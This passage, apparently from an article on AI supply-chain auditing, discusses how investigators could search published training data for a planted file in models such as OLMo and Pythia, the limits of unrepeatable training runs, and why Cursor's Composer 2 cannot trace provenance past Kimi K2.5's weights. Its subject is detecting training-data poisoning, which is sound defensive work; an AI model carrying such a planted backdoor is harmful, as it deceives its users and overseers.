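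Some open-source projects, including OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, publish their data and training recipes along with the weights, so investigators could search that data for a planted file. But the investigators would have to trust that the developers used exactly what they published, because nobody can repeat those training runs exactly. Donaghy and colleagues describe Open-1B as the first language model whose training run can be repeated exactly, but it is far smaller than the models that companies use to write software.

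A developer that builds on another developer's model can't complete the training record alone. Cursor could attest every step it took to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, but the record would still begin with a hash of Kimi's weights. Only Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could extend it back to the original training data.
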